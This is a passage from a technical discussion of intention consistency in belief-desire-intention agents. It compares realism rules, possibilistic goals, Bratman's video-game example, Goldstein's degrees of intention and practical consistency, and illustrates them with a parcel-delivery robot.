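Bratman's asymmetry thesis is that it is irrational to intend to do something while believing that one will not do it, but rational to intend it without believing that one will. Rao and Georgeff extended the thesis to the other pairs of attitudes, and Fasli lists nine resulting principles and the rules that satisfy them. Fasli's "desires" must be consistent, so they are goals in the sense used here, and the table calls them that. The last row covers three principles about side effects.

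| Principle | Strong realism | Plain realism | Weak realism |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never intends φ while believing ¬φ | yes | yes | yes |
| Never intends φ while having ¬φ as a goal | yes | yes | yes |
| Never has φ as a goal while believing ¬φ | yes | yes | yes |
| Can intend φ without believing φ | no | yes | yes |
| Can intend φ without having φ as a goal | no | yes | yes |
| Can have φ as a goal without believing φ | no | yes | yes |
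| Can believe φ without having φ as a goal | yes | no | yes |
| Can believe φ without intending φ | yes | no | yes |
| Can have φ as a goal without intending φ | yes | no | yes |
| Need not adopt believed side effects | yes | no | yes |

Weak realism satisfies every principle in the table, but this is limited support for it, because the table cannot show that it requires enough of an agent. All three rules satisfy the principles in the top three rows, which forbid something. The remaining rows list things that an agent should be free to do, and a rule that requires less leaves an agent freer. As Fasli defines the rules, both strong and plain realism imply weak realism, so weak realism was bound to do at least as well on these rows.

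Fasli also describes four rules between plain and weak realism that would suit agents willing to take risks. The one that satisfies the most principles requires only that every intention be a goal and that the agent's goals not contradict its beliefs. It avoids the side-effect problem and fails only the principle in the fifth row. That principle arguably should fail, since it is hard to see why an agent would intend something that is not among its goals.

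The "no" entries for strong realism depend on Fasli's definition, which uses set inclusion, so every belief world is a goal world and every goal world is an intention world. This implies Rao and Georgeff's condition, because every world is a sub-world of itself, but their condition does not imply Fasli's. When the robot chose to deliver A, its goal worlds lost the branches for B and for no delivery, so they were sub-worlds of the belief worlds but not belief worlds themselves. If Fasli's inclusion held for worlds with branches, the robot could aim for A to arrive on every branch only if it already believed that A would arrive whatever it did.

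Fasli deals with this by interpreting the axioms so that "if the agent intends φ, it believes φ" means that the agent believes φ is achievable at some future time. φ then stands for an option, which brings the axiom back to Rao and Georgeff's. Under this reading, the "no" in the fourth row does not imply that the agent is overconfident. Bratman's forgetful cyclist can intend to stop at the bookstore without believing that he will stop, provided that stopping is an option in every belief world. This condition is still stronger than what Bratman asked for. In *Asymmetry Thesis and Side-Effect Problems in Linear-Time and Branching-Time Intention Logics* (1991), Rao and Georgeff, who invented strong realism, judged that it solves all the side-effect problems but captures only a weak form of the asymmetry thesis.

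Weak realism is also hard to apply when worlds are branching trees. The robot believes that it could choose to deliver nothing, so "A arrives on every branch" is false in all its belief worlds. If its goal worlds had to overlap with these worlds, the robot could not aim to make A's arrival inevitable. The overlap condition works better for time lines, where "A arrives" is either true or false in each world. The examples below use time lines for plain and weak realism and trees for strong realism.

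### Several goals under each rule

With a normal goal operator, weak realism requires an agent's goals to be jointly consistent with its beliefs, even though the axiom mentions only a single goal φ. If A and B are both goals, then A ∧ B is also a goal, so the agent must not believe that A ∧ B is false. The same holds for any number of goals. In terms of worlds, at least one world is both a goal world and a belief world. Every goal is true in that world, so the agent considers it possible that all of them come true together. Plain realism has the same consequence, because all its goal worlds are belief worlds.

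This comes close to Bratman's strong consistency, but it depends on the goal operator as much as on the axiom. Suppose a designer stores the robot's goals as separate items that do not merge, and checks each one against the axiom. The goals for parcels A and B both pass, because the robot considers it possible that A arrives and possible that B arrives. The check does not cover A ∧ B, because A ∧ B is not a goal. The formula GOAL φ → ¬BEL ¬φ therefore requires joint consistency in a system that merges goals, but only individual consistency in one that does not. To require joint consistency without merging goals, the designer has to apply the check to the whole set.

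Strong realism works differently because goals can concern options. Believing that A is an option and that B is an option does not mean believing that both together are, so the robot can have the goals of keeping each delivery possible. It cannot have the goals of making both inevitable, and making even one inevitable is enough to cause a conflict:

1. Suppose the robot has the goals that A arrives on every branch and that B arrives on some branch.
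2. Pick any goal world. It has a branch on which B arrives, and A arrives on that branch too.
3. So "both arrive on some branch" is true in every goal world, which makes it a goal.
4. This statement says that an option exists, so by strong realism the robot believes it.

The robot believes the opposite, so it cannot have these two goals. With more goals, the same argument works if all but one are inevitable. With three parcels of 20 units each, for example, the robot can make the first delivery inevitable and keep the second and third as options. Its goal worlds then contain one branch where it delivers the first and second parcels and another where it delivers the first and third. If it also makes the second delivery inevitable, the third can no longer be an option.

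Suppose now that the robot does not know whether its battery holds 50 or 70 units, and that delivering both A and B takes 60. The table shows whether each rule lets the robot aim to deliver both.

| Rule | Battery certainly holds 50 | Battery holds 50 or 70 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strong realism | no | no |
| Plain realism | no | yes, but "the battery holds 70" becomes a goal |
| Weak realism | no | yes |

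Strong realism excludes the pair of goals because the world with 50 units has no branch on which both parcels arrive. Plain realism allows the pair, but the goal worlds must come from the time lines in which both parcels arrive. The battery holds 70 units in all of these, so holding 70 units also becomes a goal, which is the side-effect problem again. Weak realism avoids this by allowing an extra goal world in which the robot delivers both parcels with 50 units. The three rules therefore agree on goals that the agent is sure it cannot achieve together, but disagree when it is unsure. Bratman's wording, that the whole plan should be realizable while the beliefs are true, is closer to weak realism here.

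Even strong realism does not guarantee that the agent knows how to achieve its goals together. Each belief world must have a branch that achieves them, but it can be a different branch in each world. If A's recipient may be in either of two offices, the robot may believe that it can deliver A but not know which office to go to.

*Intention Is Commitment with Expectation* (Creel, Menzel and Ioerger, 2007) discusses Munindar Singh's objection to Cohen and Levesque's definition of intending an action, which requires the agent to believe, just before it acts, that it is about to do the whole intended action. An agent with two intentions must therefore know in advance how to interleave the steps of both plans. If a robot sets out with two parcels and decides the order of the stops on the way, it may deliver both without having fulfilled its intentions under this definition. Creel and colleagues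 instead define a weaker, future-directed intention, which commits the agent to bringing something about without requiring a complete plan. Only the stronger intention, to act now, requires the agent to believe that a particular sequence of actions will succeed. The goal worlds remain inside the belief worlds, so the agent's weaker intentions are still jointly consistent with its beliefs.

### Goals the agent has already achieved

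The programming language GOAL also compares goals with beliefs, but it rejects goals that the agent believes it has already achieved, whereas the realism rules exclude goals that the agent believes it cannot achieve. GOAL therefore accepts deliveries that the battery does not have enough charge for, and weak realism would accept the goal of delivering parcel A even when it has already arrived.

Cohen and Levesque use both checks. Meyer and colleagues restate Cohen and Levesque's definition this way: an agent has φ as an achievement goal if it prefers that φ eventually be true and believes that φ is false now. Because of realism, the agent also cannot believe that φ will never be true. Andreas Herzig and Dominique Longin proposed that the agent need only lack the belief that φ is true now, as in GOAL, and that it should prefer to eventually *believe* φ.

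The second change excludes goals that an agent could never know it had achieved. Suppose a general sends a message to another general and believes that no news of its arrival will ever come back. Under Cohen and Levesque's definition, the message's arrival can still be an achievement goal, even though the general expects never to have reason to drop it as achieved. Under Herzig and Longin's definition it cannot, because the general expects never to believe that the message has arrived.

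### Degrees of belief

All the rules so far treat a world as either possible or impossible. Da Costa Pereira and Tettamanzi, in *Belief-Goal Relationships in Possibilistic Goal Generation* (2010), give each world a degree of possibility π between 0 and 1, with at least one world at 1. In possibility theory, the possibility of a statement, or of a set of statements together, is the highest degree of any world in which it is true, whereas probability theory would add the degrees. The degree to which the agent believes φ is 1 minus the possibility of ¬φ. If the agent knows nothing about φ, then φ and ¬φ both have possibility 1 and the agent believes each to degree 0.

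A set S of desires is consistent with the agent's beliefs if its possibility, written Π(S), is greater than 0. This checks the desires jointly, because Π(S) depends on worlds where every desire in S is true. If an agent desires p and q but fully believes that p rules out q, then Π({p, q}) is 0 even though p and q do not logically contradict each other. The check does not need a normal operator because it applies directly to the set.

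The agent can also set a threshold γ and accept a set of goals S only if Π(S) ≥ γ. All the goals must then be true together in at least one world with π ≥ γ. This amounts to weak realism with those worlds as the belief worlds. A higher threshold leaves fewer belief worlds and makes the agent more careful.

For example, suppose the robot with the uncertain battery starts with no idea whether it has 50 or 70 units, and then a gauge that it trusts to degree 0.7 reads 50. Da Costa Pereira and Tettamanzi's rule for new information limits the possibility of worlds that contradict a source to 1 minus the trust in that source. The possibility of the worlds with 70 units therefore drops to 0.3, and the robot believes to degree 0.7 that it has 50 units. Delivering B has possibility 1, while delivering both parcels has possibility 0.3. Suppose also that the robot's desire to deliver B has degree 0.8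 and its desire to deliver both has degree 1.

- With γ = 0.3, the robot aims to deliver both, because this is the most desirable set that reaches the threshold.
- With γ = 1, it aims to deliver only B.

Da Costa Pereira and Tettamanzi's agent always uses the highest threshold at which it can have any goals, so it would choose B. They describe this policy as pragmatic and risk-averse. It is also quite rigid, because as long as some desire has possibility 1, the agent ignores every set with a lower possibility, however desirable.

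The framework gives a graded version of the asymmetry thesis. If φ is a goal at threshold γ, the agent believes ¬φ to degree at most 1 − γ. At γ = 0.3, the robot can aim for both deliveries while believing to degree 0.7 that it will not make both. At γ = 1, it cannot have a goal if it believes even slightly that the goal will fail. At any threshold, the agent may have a goal without believing that it will achieve that goal.

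The framework also avoids the side-effect problem without using Rao and Georgeff's extra goal worlds. The patient's goal set contains a formula for the filling but none for the pain. The set passes the check because there is a possible world with a filling, even though that world also contains pain.

However, the framework's measure of desirability gives an agent little reason to have several goals, because a world is only as desirable as the strongest desire it fulfils. If the robot desired A to degree 0.6 and B to degree 0.8, delivering both would have a desirability of only 0.8. This is why the example needed a separate desire for the two deliveries together. In da Costa Pereira and Tettamanzi's own example, an academic has had a conference paper accepted, and his desire to pay the registration fee has degree 1. His co-author has said that he cannot travel. The academic believes this to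 degree 0.75, so his desire to present the paper himself also has degree 0.75. Doing both has possibility 1, but the algorithm selects only the registration because adding the presentation would not make the set more desirable.

Possibility and probability also give different results for long lists of goals. Suppose the robot has enough charge to deliver ten parcels, and each recipient independently has a 90% chance of being home. The probability that all ten are home is about 35%. But that is also the most likely outcome, so an agent that ranks worlds by plausibility can give it possibility degree 1. All ten deliveries then pass the joint check at the highest threshold, although at least one will probably fail.

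## Whether it can be rational to pursue goals believed incompatible

The robot with ten parcels could still hope to deliver them all. Sometimes, though, an agent is certain that it cannot achieve all its goals, and it still seems sensible to pursue each of them. Three claims about such an agent look plausible but cannot all be true:

1. It can be rational to try for each of two ends while believing that they exclude each other.
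2. Whoever tries for an end intends it.
3. A rational agent's intentions are jointly consistent with its beliefs.

Bratman rejects the second claim, while most of his critics reject the third. A programmer who follows Bratman keeps the joint check but applies it to fewer goals, whereas one who follows the critics needs a different check.

### The linked video games

Bratman's example has three stages. In the first, he plays a video game in which he has to guide a missile into a target. The game is hard and he doubts that he will succeed, but he hits the target through skill, and he seems to do so intentionally. In the second, he plays two such games at once, one with each hand. He hits target 1 and misses target 2. He still hits target 1 intentionally, since missing target 2 does not change that. In the third, he knows that the machines are linked and will both shut down if he is about to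 hit both targets at once, so he can hit either target but not both. There is a reward for hitting either. He decides to play both games anyway, because he thinks the better chance of hitting one target outweighs the risk of a shutdown.

Playing both games is a good strategy only when each is hard to win. Suppose each attempt would succeed with probability p, independently of the other, and a double success always shuts the machines down with no reward. Playing one game wins the reward with probability p, and playing both wins it with probability 2p(1 − p), which is larger whenever p is below one half. At p = 0.3, playing both raises the chance of a reward from 30% to 42%, but at p = 0.9 it lowers the chance from 90% to 18%.

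Bratman uses the example against what he calls the Simple View, that to do something intentionally one must intend to do it. The argument goes:

1. Suppose that in the third stage he hits target 1 through skill. Then he hits it intentionally.
2. By the Simple View, he intends to hit target 1.
3. His attitude to target 2 is exactly the same, so he intends to hit target 2 as well.
4. He knows that he cannot hit both, so these intentions are inconsistent with his beliefs and he is irrational to have them.
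5. But he is not irrational, since giving each game a try is perfectly reasonable.

He concludes that the Simple View is false and that he intends to hit neither target.

A defender of the Simple View could object to step 4 by claiming that only intentions about the future have to be consistent. Bratman replies that he might have planned the games that morning as part of his day, and that the intentions still belong to this plan when he starts to play. He adds that nobody holds beliefs about the present to a lower standard of consistency than beliefs about the future. The defender could instead say that the reward is a good enough reason to have both intentions despite the inconsistency. Bratman answers that the reward is a reason to *try* for each target, which he can do without intending to hit each one. He allows that someone with an unusual character might have to intend both in order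 to try properly.

Step 1 can also be challenged. Perhaps the player intentionally hits only "one target or the other", and an intention to do that is consistent with his beliefs. Bratman agrees that this would correctly describe someone who fires a single shot at two targets standing close together. In the video games, however, the player adjusts each hand by watching a different target, and he stops trying for target 1 because he sees that he has hit that target.

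Bratman suggests that the player might intend to try to hit each target, to hit each target if he can, or just to hit one of the two. Bratman says that hitting target 1 is in the "motivational potential" of such an intention, which means that the player could hit target 1 intentionally while carrying the intention out. He admits that the term is a placeholder for a fuller theory. It also applies to side effects. A marathon runner who knows that the race will wear out a treasured pair of sneakers may wear them out intentionally without intending to, and shows this by not looking for ways to wear them out.

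The player's hands move in the same way whether he intends to hit target 1 or only to try, but Bratman argues that the two intentions affect his planning differently. If the player intended to hit target 1, he would have to reject any other intention that he believed incompatible with hitting it. An intention only to try does not require this. Similarly, a robot that intends to deliver parcel A should refuse tasks that would leave it too little charge to deliver A, while a robot that intends only to try might accept them.

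This defence makes the consistency requirement true partly by definition, because a state that does not restrict other plans does not count as an intention and so cannot be a counterexample. But Bratman required consistency because intentions coordinate plans, so it is reasonable to apply the requirement only to states that do this.

Others think that the player intends to hit both targets. In *An alternative norm of intention consistency*, Núñez (2020) sets out three arguments for this view without endorsing them. The first is that trying to do something implies intending to do it. The second is that intending something is having settled on it as a goal, and the player has settled on hitting each target. The last is the Simple View. If any of these arguments works, the player has two inconsistent intentions and is still rational, so the third of the opening claims is false.

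Part of this disagreement is about the word "intend". Both sides can accept that the player makes two separately guided attempts and has no plan that needs both to succeed. An agent program can store these attempts as one type of item and the commitments that restrict other plans as another, whatever the programmer calls them. Keeping the two types apart is harder when an agent has many goals and plans for each in detail.

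### One hundred resolutions and twenty cathedrals

In the logics with a single set of goal worlds, goals merge by definition. The claim that a rational agent's goals should merge, known as agglomeration, needs an argument. Rachar lists it among the norms of practical reason, alongside consistency, stability and the requirement to intend the means to one's ends. Butterfill (2025), in *Three strategies for shared intention*, states a version that does not require anyone to form the combined intention. On this version, people should not knowingly have several intentions if it would be a mistake to have one intention combining them. He notes that the principle is still controversial.

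In *A Preface Paradox for Intention*, Goldstein (2016) adapts a well-known puzzle about belief to argue that an agent can rationally intend each of several things without intending to do them all. In the original puzzle, a historian has researched every claim in a long book and believes each one, but admits in the preface that at least one of them is false. The historian seems reasonable, even though these beliefs cannot all be true.

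In the first of Goldstein's two cases, Sam spends New Year's Day choosing 100 carefully researched resolutions, all compatible with one another. An all-knowing demon then reveals that at least one of them would turn out so badly that carrying out all 100 would be worse than not doing so. The demon offers to thwart the harmful one without identifying it, and gives Sam a button that cancels the offer. Sam accepts and forms two more intentions, not to press the button and to have one of the 100 actions thwarted. Sam now intends each of the 100 actions and also intends that they not all happen.

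Goldstein defends Sam with the principle that people should not intend what they believe to be worse than the alternative. Sam believes that each action, taken alone, is better than not doing it, so the principle allows each intention. Agglomeration would require Sam to intend to do all 100, but the principle forbids this because Sam believes that doing all of them would be worse than leaving something out.

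The second case is closer to the robot's problem. Susan wants to visit 20 cathedrals but can afford admission to only 19. She also knows that cathedrals close for special events and that transport workers go on strike, so she is quite sure that at least one visit will not happen. She plans the route and the day for all 20, and intends to skip at least one. Each visit is possible, but she believes that visiting all 20 is impossible, so she cannot rationally intend the whole set.

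Suppose each cathedral has an independent 5% chance of being closed on the day Susan plans to visit. The chance that all 20 are open is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one is closed is about 64%. Susan would be 95% sure of a closure only if each cathedral had about a 14% chance of being closed, but her plan makes sense even at 5%. If she dropped one cathedral in advance, she would visit 19 × 0.95 = 18.05 on average. If she plans all 20 and stops when her money runs out after 19, she visits 18.64 on average, more than half a visit extra, since she misses an open cathedral only when all 20 are open.

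Bratman could reply that Susan, like the video game player, intends only to try to visit each cathedral. Goldstein accepts this reply for two actions but finds it less plausible as the number of actions grows. Susan has looked up the route and price for every cathedral and given each one a day, as people do when they intend something. If she only intends to try, a small shortage of money has turned 20 ordinary intentions into intentions to try. In the extreme case, a person who learned that their intentions could not all be fulfilled together would have no ordinary intentions left. Goldstein also asks what Susan would intend if she learned that she could not even *try* to do everything on her list.

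A better reply on Bratman's side uses conditional intentions. Susan could intend to visit the first 19 cathedrals, and to visit the last one if she has money left. This plan is consistent with her beliefs, because an unmet condition does not count as a failure, and it gives her the same 18.64 visits. Sam could likewise intend to do each thing unless the demon prevents it. The cases therefore do not show that an agent needs inconsistent intentions to do well, but they do show that an agent that stores 20 unconditional goals may be behaving sensibly, even though a strict joint check would make it drop one.

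Goldstein reports that Sam Shpall independently found a case similar to the cathedral case, in which an agent intends a series of actions while believing that they cannot all be carried out. This conflicts with two norms taken together. Under the first, it is irrational to intend something while believing that one will not do it. Under the second, if it is permissible to intend A and permissible to intend B, then it is permissible to intend both together. Shpall considers giving up the first norm. Goldstein replies that this would not help Susan, who also intends to skip at least one cathedral. If she combined her 20 visits into one intention, it would directly contradict her intention to skip at least one.

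A 2010 defence of agglomeration restricts the principle to intentions that compete for execution, on the grounds that real agents have limited resources. This argument has some merit, since an agent with limited time cannot keep every possible plan open. However, Susan's visits compete for her money, and she still does better by planning all 20.

Niko Kolodny goes further in *The Myth of Practical Consistency* (2008) and doubts that consistency is a norm at all. On his view, an agent should respond to its reasons, and inconsistent intentions usually look irrational because the agent usually lacks a good reason for at least one of them. When the agent has good reason to pursue both ends, as in the video games, there is nothing to criticize. A designer who accepts this should treat a consistency check as just a quick way to find plans that waste effort, and should let a comparison of the plans'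 likely results overrule it.

### Forbidding only intentions that defeat other ends

Núñez suggests a weaker norm, modelled on a change that philosophers had already made to the requirement that people intend whatever they believe necessary for their ends. John Broome and others require people to intend only those means that they believe will not come about unless they intend them. Suppose someone has to wake at six to catch a flight, and a neighbour's donkey brays at six every morning. This person doesn't need to intend to wake at six, because the braying will wake them anyway. Or suppose a doctor has to give a patient so much morphine for pain that it will kill the patient, and also needs to free the bed for someone else. The death is necessary for freeing the bed, but the doctor need not intend it, because it will come about as a side effect of the pain relief.

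Núñez makes the same change to consistency. In the two norms below, e and e* are ends:

- End consistency: an agent that intends e and believes that e* would prevent e does not intend e*.
- End-intention consistency: an agent that intends e and believes that *its intending e\** would prevent e does not intend e*.

The video game player violates the first norm but not the second. Hitting target 2 would prevent the player from hitting target 1, but the player believes that *intending* to hit target 2 would not, because the shot will probably miss. If target 1 were so easy that the player was sure to hit it by intending to, the player would believe that this intention would prevent a hit on target 2, and the second norm would forbid having both intentions. This seems right, since with easy targets the second game only gets in the way.

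The norm also handles the robot with parcels A and B and 50 units of charge. If the robot intends to deliver A, it expects to succeed and to have too little charge left for B, so the norm forbids it to intend both. The norm allows Susan to keep her 20 intentions, because she does not believe of any one visit that intending it will prevent another.

Núñez claims only that people who reject end consistency because of the video games can still accept the new norm, not that the norm is true. He thinks even those who share Kolodny's doubts could accept that rational people always satisfy it, because nobody has described a case in which an agent has most reason to violate it.

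The new norm compares one end with one intention, so it can miss conflicts among three or more goals. Suppose the robot has three parcels that take 20 units each, has not chosen an order, and is sure that it will deliver any parcel it gets to. It believes that one delivery will fail, but not that intending any particular delivery will prevent any other particular one. The norm therefore allows all three intentions, although no uncertain event could let the robot complete all three deliveries. If the robot fixes the order first, it knows which parcel it will fail to deliver, and the norm applies. A designer would have to run the check after the robot has scheduled its deliveries, or restate the norm for whole sets of goals.

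### Degrees of intention

Goldstein's solution is to let intentions come in degrees between 0 and 1, much as confidence in a belief does. He defines the degree of an intention as a weighted sum of the strengths of three dispositions that Bratman associates with intending: to do the thing, to avoid reconsidering it, and to look for means to it. The strength of a disposition is the proportion of relevant possible cases in which the agent shows it.

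Ordinary speech provides some evidence for partial intentions. Lennertz (2023) argues that in some typical situations, speakers use sentences like "I will probably go to the store" to express either an intention to go without a belief that they will, or a partial intention that does not commit them to going.

Goldstein holds that a rational agent's degrees obey the probability calculus: no degree is below 0, a logical truth has degree 1, and the degree of "A or B" is the sum of the degrees of A and B when they exclude each other. One of his arguments compares an agent's degrees with ideal ones. If a given possible world is the best one, the ideal degrees are 1 for everything that happens in it and 0 for everything else. The sum of the squared differences between the agent's degrees and the ideal ones measures how far the agent falls short.

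For example, suppose someone intends to go out and also intends to stay in, each to degree 0.7. Whichever option is best, the squared distances from the ideal degrees of 1 and 0 total 0.3² + 0.7² = 0.58. Degrees of 0.5 and 0.5, which obey the calculus, give a total of 0.50, so they are closer to the ideal in both cases. A theorem guarantees that degrees can be improved in this way exactly when they break the calculus.

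The theory then needs a rule for when an agent fully intends something. Goldstein gives a full intention a value of R if it matches the best world and a penalty of W if it does not. If the agent intends A to degree d, fully intending A has an expected value of dR − (1 − d)W. This is positive exactly when d is greater than W/(W + R), so the agent should fully intend anything it intends to a degree above that threshold. If W is nine times R, the threshold is 0.9.

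This explains why the video games and the cathedrals seem different. The player knows that she cannot hit both targets, so her degrees of intending each hit can add up to at most 1 and cannot both be above one half. With a threshold of 0.9, she cannot fully intend both, as Bratman said. Susan is certain to skip at least one cathedral, so her degrees of intending to skip each one must add up to at least 1. A total of 1, shared equally among 20 cathedrals, gives a degree of 0.05 for skipping each and 0.95 for visiting it. She can therefore fully intend all 20 visits and fully intend to skip at least one. More generally, when an agent can achieve any n − 1 of its n goals but not all n, it can fully intend every one if the threshold is below (n − 1)/n. A threshold of 0.9 requires at least 11 goals.

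The threshold must be at least one half, or an agent could fully intend both A and not-A. Above that, in the theory, the values of W and R determine the threshold. A designer who sets it very close to 1 will in practice enforce joint consistency.

An agent's degrees also change when it forms an intention of degree 1. Goldstein requires it to update its other degrees as it would update probabilities after learning something for certain. Once Susan fully commits to 19 of the cathedrals, her degree for the last one falls from 0.95 to 0. The theory thus allows an agent to start with more goals than it can achieve together, but requires it to choose among them as its commitments become firm.

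Goldstein admits a problem with basing degrees of intention on dispositions. A person, such as the video game player, can intend something very strongly but rarely manage to do it, so the disposition to do it is weak. Replacing "do" with "try to do" would fix this, but it would complicate his proof that the degrees add up as probabilities should. The argument from distances avoids the problem because it does not depend on what the degrees consist of.

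### Requiring one action that suits every intention

A 2019 proposal replaces consistency with practical consistency. Its proponents accept Bratman's view that intentions exist to guide and coordinate action, but deny that this requires the contents of the intentions to be compatible. They argue instead that all the intentions must be able to guide the same action at once.

Their model contains a set of possible worlds and a set of available actions. The agent's action may not settle everything, so each action K corresponds to the set of worlds that might result from it. An intention J is the set of worlds in which it is fulfilled. The definitions are:

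- K is weakly dominated by K′ with respect to J if either K cannot fulfil J or K′ is certain to fulfil it.
- K is dominated by K′ if K is weakly dominated by K′ and K′ is not weakly dominated by K.
- K is optimal for J if no available action dominates it.
- A set of intentions is practically consistent if some available action is optimal for every intention in the set.

Actions therefore fall into three classes for each intention. Those that guarantee it dominate those that only might fulfil it, which dominate those that cannot. The optimal actions are those in the best non-empty class.

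In the linked video games, no action guarantees a hit:

| Action | Intention to hit target 1 | Intention to hit target 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shoot at both | might fulfil it; optimal | might fulfil it; optimal |
| Shoot only at target 1 | might fulfil it; optimal | cannot fulfil it |
| Shoot only at target 2 | cannot fulfil it | might fulfil it; optimal |
| Don't play | cannot fulfil it | cannot fulfil it |

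Shooting at both targets is optimal for both intentions, so the intentions are practically consistent even though there is no world in which both are fulfilled.

This result depends on ignoring probabilities. If each shot has a 30% chance of success, a player who shoots only at target 1 has a 30% chance of hitting it. Shooting at both targets lowers this to 21%, because the second shot may trigger the shutdown. The proponents allow a designer to replace their ordering with another decision principle, such as choosing the action with the highest expected value. If an optimal action must maximize the chance of fulfilling the intention, shooting at both is optimal for neither intention, and the pair becomes practically inconsistent. The same happens to Susan, since she is less likely to visit any given cathedral if she leaves it until last than if she goes there first.

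Other examples support the proposal better. Suppose the recipients of A and B share a nearby office and the robot knows that exactly one of them is at work today. It can take both parcels to the office or stay where it is. Only going could deliver either parcel, so going is optimal for both intentions however the designer treats probabilities. The robot can therefore have two incompatible intentions and still easily decide what to do. It could instead have the single intention of delivering one parcel or the other. The proponents agree that this would also be rational, but see no need to require it.

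Intentions can also be consistent when no single action suits them all. Suppose the robot can use the ramp to deliver either A or B with certainty, or try the goods lift, which would save enough charge to deliver both. If the lift is out of order, the robot will use up its charge getting there and back and deliver nothing.

| Action | Intention that A arrives | Intention that B arrives |
| --- | --- | --- |
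| Deliver A by the ramp | guarantees it; optimal | cannot fulfil it |
| Deliver B by the ramp | cannot fulfil it | guarantees it; optimal |
| Try the goods lift | might fulfil it | might fulfil it |

The intentions are jointly consistent, since both parcels arrive if the lift works. But they are practically inconsistent, because only the first action is optimal for A and only the second is optimal for B. Agglomerating them would worsen the conflict by adding an intention to deliver both parcels, which only the lift could fulfil. The robot would then have three intentions, each with a different optimal action.

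This verdict is hard to accept when the lift is reliable. If it works 99% of the time, trying it delivers 1.98 parcels on average, while taking either ramp delivers one. Practical consistency still requires the robot to give up one of its intentions, because the ramp is certain and the lift is not. Its proponents reject weighing intentions against each other because they treat each as an unconditional commitment. That may be a fair account of human intentions, but most designers would want a delivery robot to accept a 1% risk to one parcel for the sake of another.

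The proponents also prove when the old and new norms agree. An intention satisfies the *own-action condition* if its fulfilment depends only on which action the agent performs. In the model, this means that every action either guarantees the intention or rules it out. If each of an agent's intentions is possible and satisfies this condition, then the intentions are jointly consistent exactly when they are practically consistent. The proof is short:

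1. Under the condition, an action is optimal for an intention exactly when it guarantees it. Each intention is possible, so at least one action guarantees it.
2. Suppose the intentions are jointly consistent. Then there is a world in which all of them are fulfilled. The action that leads to this world does not rule out any of them, so it guarantees them all and is optimal for each.
3. Suppose instead that some action is optimal for every intention. Then it guarantees them all, so they are all fulfilled in any world that results from it.

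The norms can therefore differ only when the agent's choice leaves some outcome open. Bratman's reply, which describes the player as intending to try, replaces two intentions about outcomes with two intentions about actions. "Hit target 1" does not satisfy the own-action condition, but "shoot at target 1" and "shoot at target 2" do, and the player can do both by playing both games. By the theorem, the old norm and the new one agree on these two intentions.

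### What a designer should check

*AGM-Style Revision of Beliefs and Intentions from a Database Perspective (Preliminary Version)* (2016) gives an example of a conflict that a check must detect. An agent wants to attend a workshop and then a conference, but its budget will not cover both. An earlier system accepted both intentions because it checked each one separately. None of the arguments for pursuing incompatible goals applies here, because the example involves no chance.

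The table compares the four norms on the main cases. It uses a threshold of 0.9 for degrees of intention and the version of practical consistency that ignores probabilities.

| Norm | Question for the designer | A and B with 50 units | Linked video games | 20 cathedrals | Goods lift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Joint consistency | Could all the goals come about together? | no | no | no | yes |
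| End-intention consistency | Would adopting one goal defeat another? | no | yes | yes | depends on the expected route |
| Degrees of intention | Can every goal's degree be above the threshold? | no | no | yes | yes |
| Practical consistency | Is one action optimal for every goal? | no | yes | yes | no |

"Yes" means the norm allows the agent to have all the goals. In the example of the two deliveries, the agent knows what its actions will do, and none of the four norms allows it to have both goals. A designer can therefore apply the joint check to goals like these without settling the philosophical dispute.

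When success depends partly on chance, the joint check is best applied to the actions the agent plans to take. Susan's plan to visit cathedrals until the money runs out passes this check, and so does the player's plan to shoot at both targets. The designer must separately judge whether the plan gives each end a good enough chance. If each of two incompatible ends only has to have some minimum probability of coming about, an agent can sometimes meet that requirement by choosing between them at random.

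End-intention consistency adds a useful test of whether the agent's predicted behaviour after adopting one goal would ruin another. The test needs a model of how the agent's goals affect its behaviour. Degrees of intention are most useful for long lists of goals, where a designer may accept that a few will fail. Practical consistency correctly focuses on the available actions rather than the goals, but it is too strict for a designer willing to accept slightly less certainty about one goal for a large gain on another.

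How much overcommitment is acceptable also depends on what happens when a goal fails. If Susan reaches the last cathedral without money, she loses only a visit. A robot that discovers the shortage halfway to an office may block a corridor until someone fetches it. If Susan had promised to meet a different friend at each cathedral, she would know in advance that she could not keep all 20 promises. She would have to tell her friends that the meetings were provisional, or cancel one meeting before she left.

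## Checking and repairing several intentions in symbolic agents

A program with explicit goals also has a written library of plans for achieving them, so it has most of the information needed to check the goals together. Many programs still check each goal separately. In *Real-Time BDI Agents* (2022), for example, an agent with a new desire looks for a plan whose preconditions are true and that achieves the desire by the deadline. If the library has no such plan, the agent calls a planner to make one. The plan becomes an intention, and a scheduler orders the steps of all the intentions by deadline and priority.

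Suppose the delivery robot works this way, and the precondition of each delivery is that the robot has enough charge to make it. With 50 units of charge, the robot accepts parcel A, which needs 20, and then parcel B, which needs 40. It detects the conflict only after delivering one of them.

### Goal-plan trees and summary information

A goal-plan tree shows every way an agent's program can achieve a goal. The goal is at the root, and below it are the plans that could achieve it. Below each plan are its steps, each of which is either an action or a subgoal with its own plans. To achieve a goal, the agent needs to complete only one of its plans, but it must complete every step in that plan. Once the agent has chosen a plan for the goal and for each subgoal it encounters, the result is a complete sequence of actions, called a trace.

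Software can work out the traces before the agent runs. *Observable and Attention-Directing BDI Agents for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2021) does this when the program is compiled, so that a person working with a drone can see how much of a survey the drone has completed. The method tracks each intention separately, which is enough for reporting progress but not for finding conflicts.

A program could find conflicts by comparing every trace for one goal with every trace for another, but attaching a short summary to each node of the tree takes less computation. The summary separates what the agent is certain to need or change from what it might need or change, depending on its later choices. Clement, Durfee and colleagues derived such summaries for abstract plans, and Thangarajah, Padgham and Winikoff used them in BDI agents.

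The program calculates the need for charge from the bottom of the tree up. For a plan, it adds up the needs of the steps. For a goal, the certain need is the smallest among the available plans, and the possible need is the largest. Similarly, an effect of a goal is certain if every plan for that goal has the effect, and possible if at least one does.

Suppose the robot uses 2 units to collect each parcel. It can then reach either office by the main corridor or by a detour. For A, the main corridor takes 18 units and the detour takes 28. For B, the main corridor takes 38 and the detour takes 43.

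| | A: certain | A: possible | B: certain | B: possible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Collect the parcel | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Reach the office | 18 | 28 | 38 | 43 |
| Whole delivery | 20 | 30 | 40 | 45 |

Together, the deliveries certainly need 60 units and may need 75. The answer depends on the battery:

| Charge | Comparison | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | the cheapest plans need 60 | impossible |
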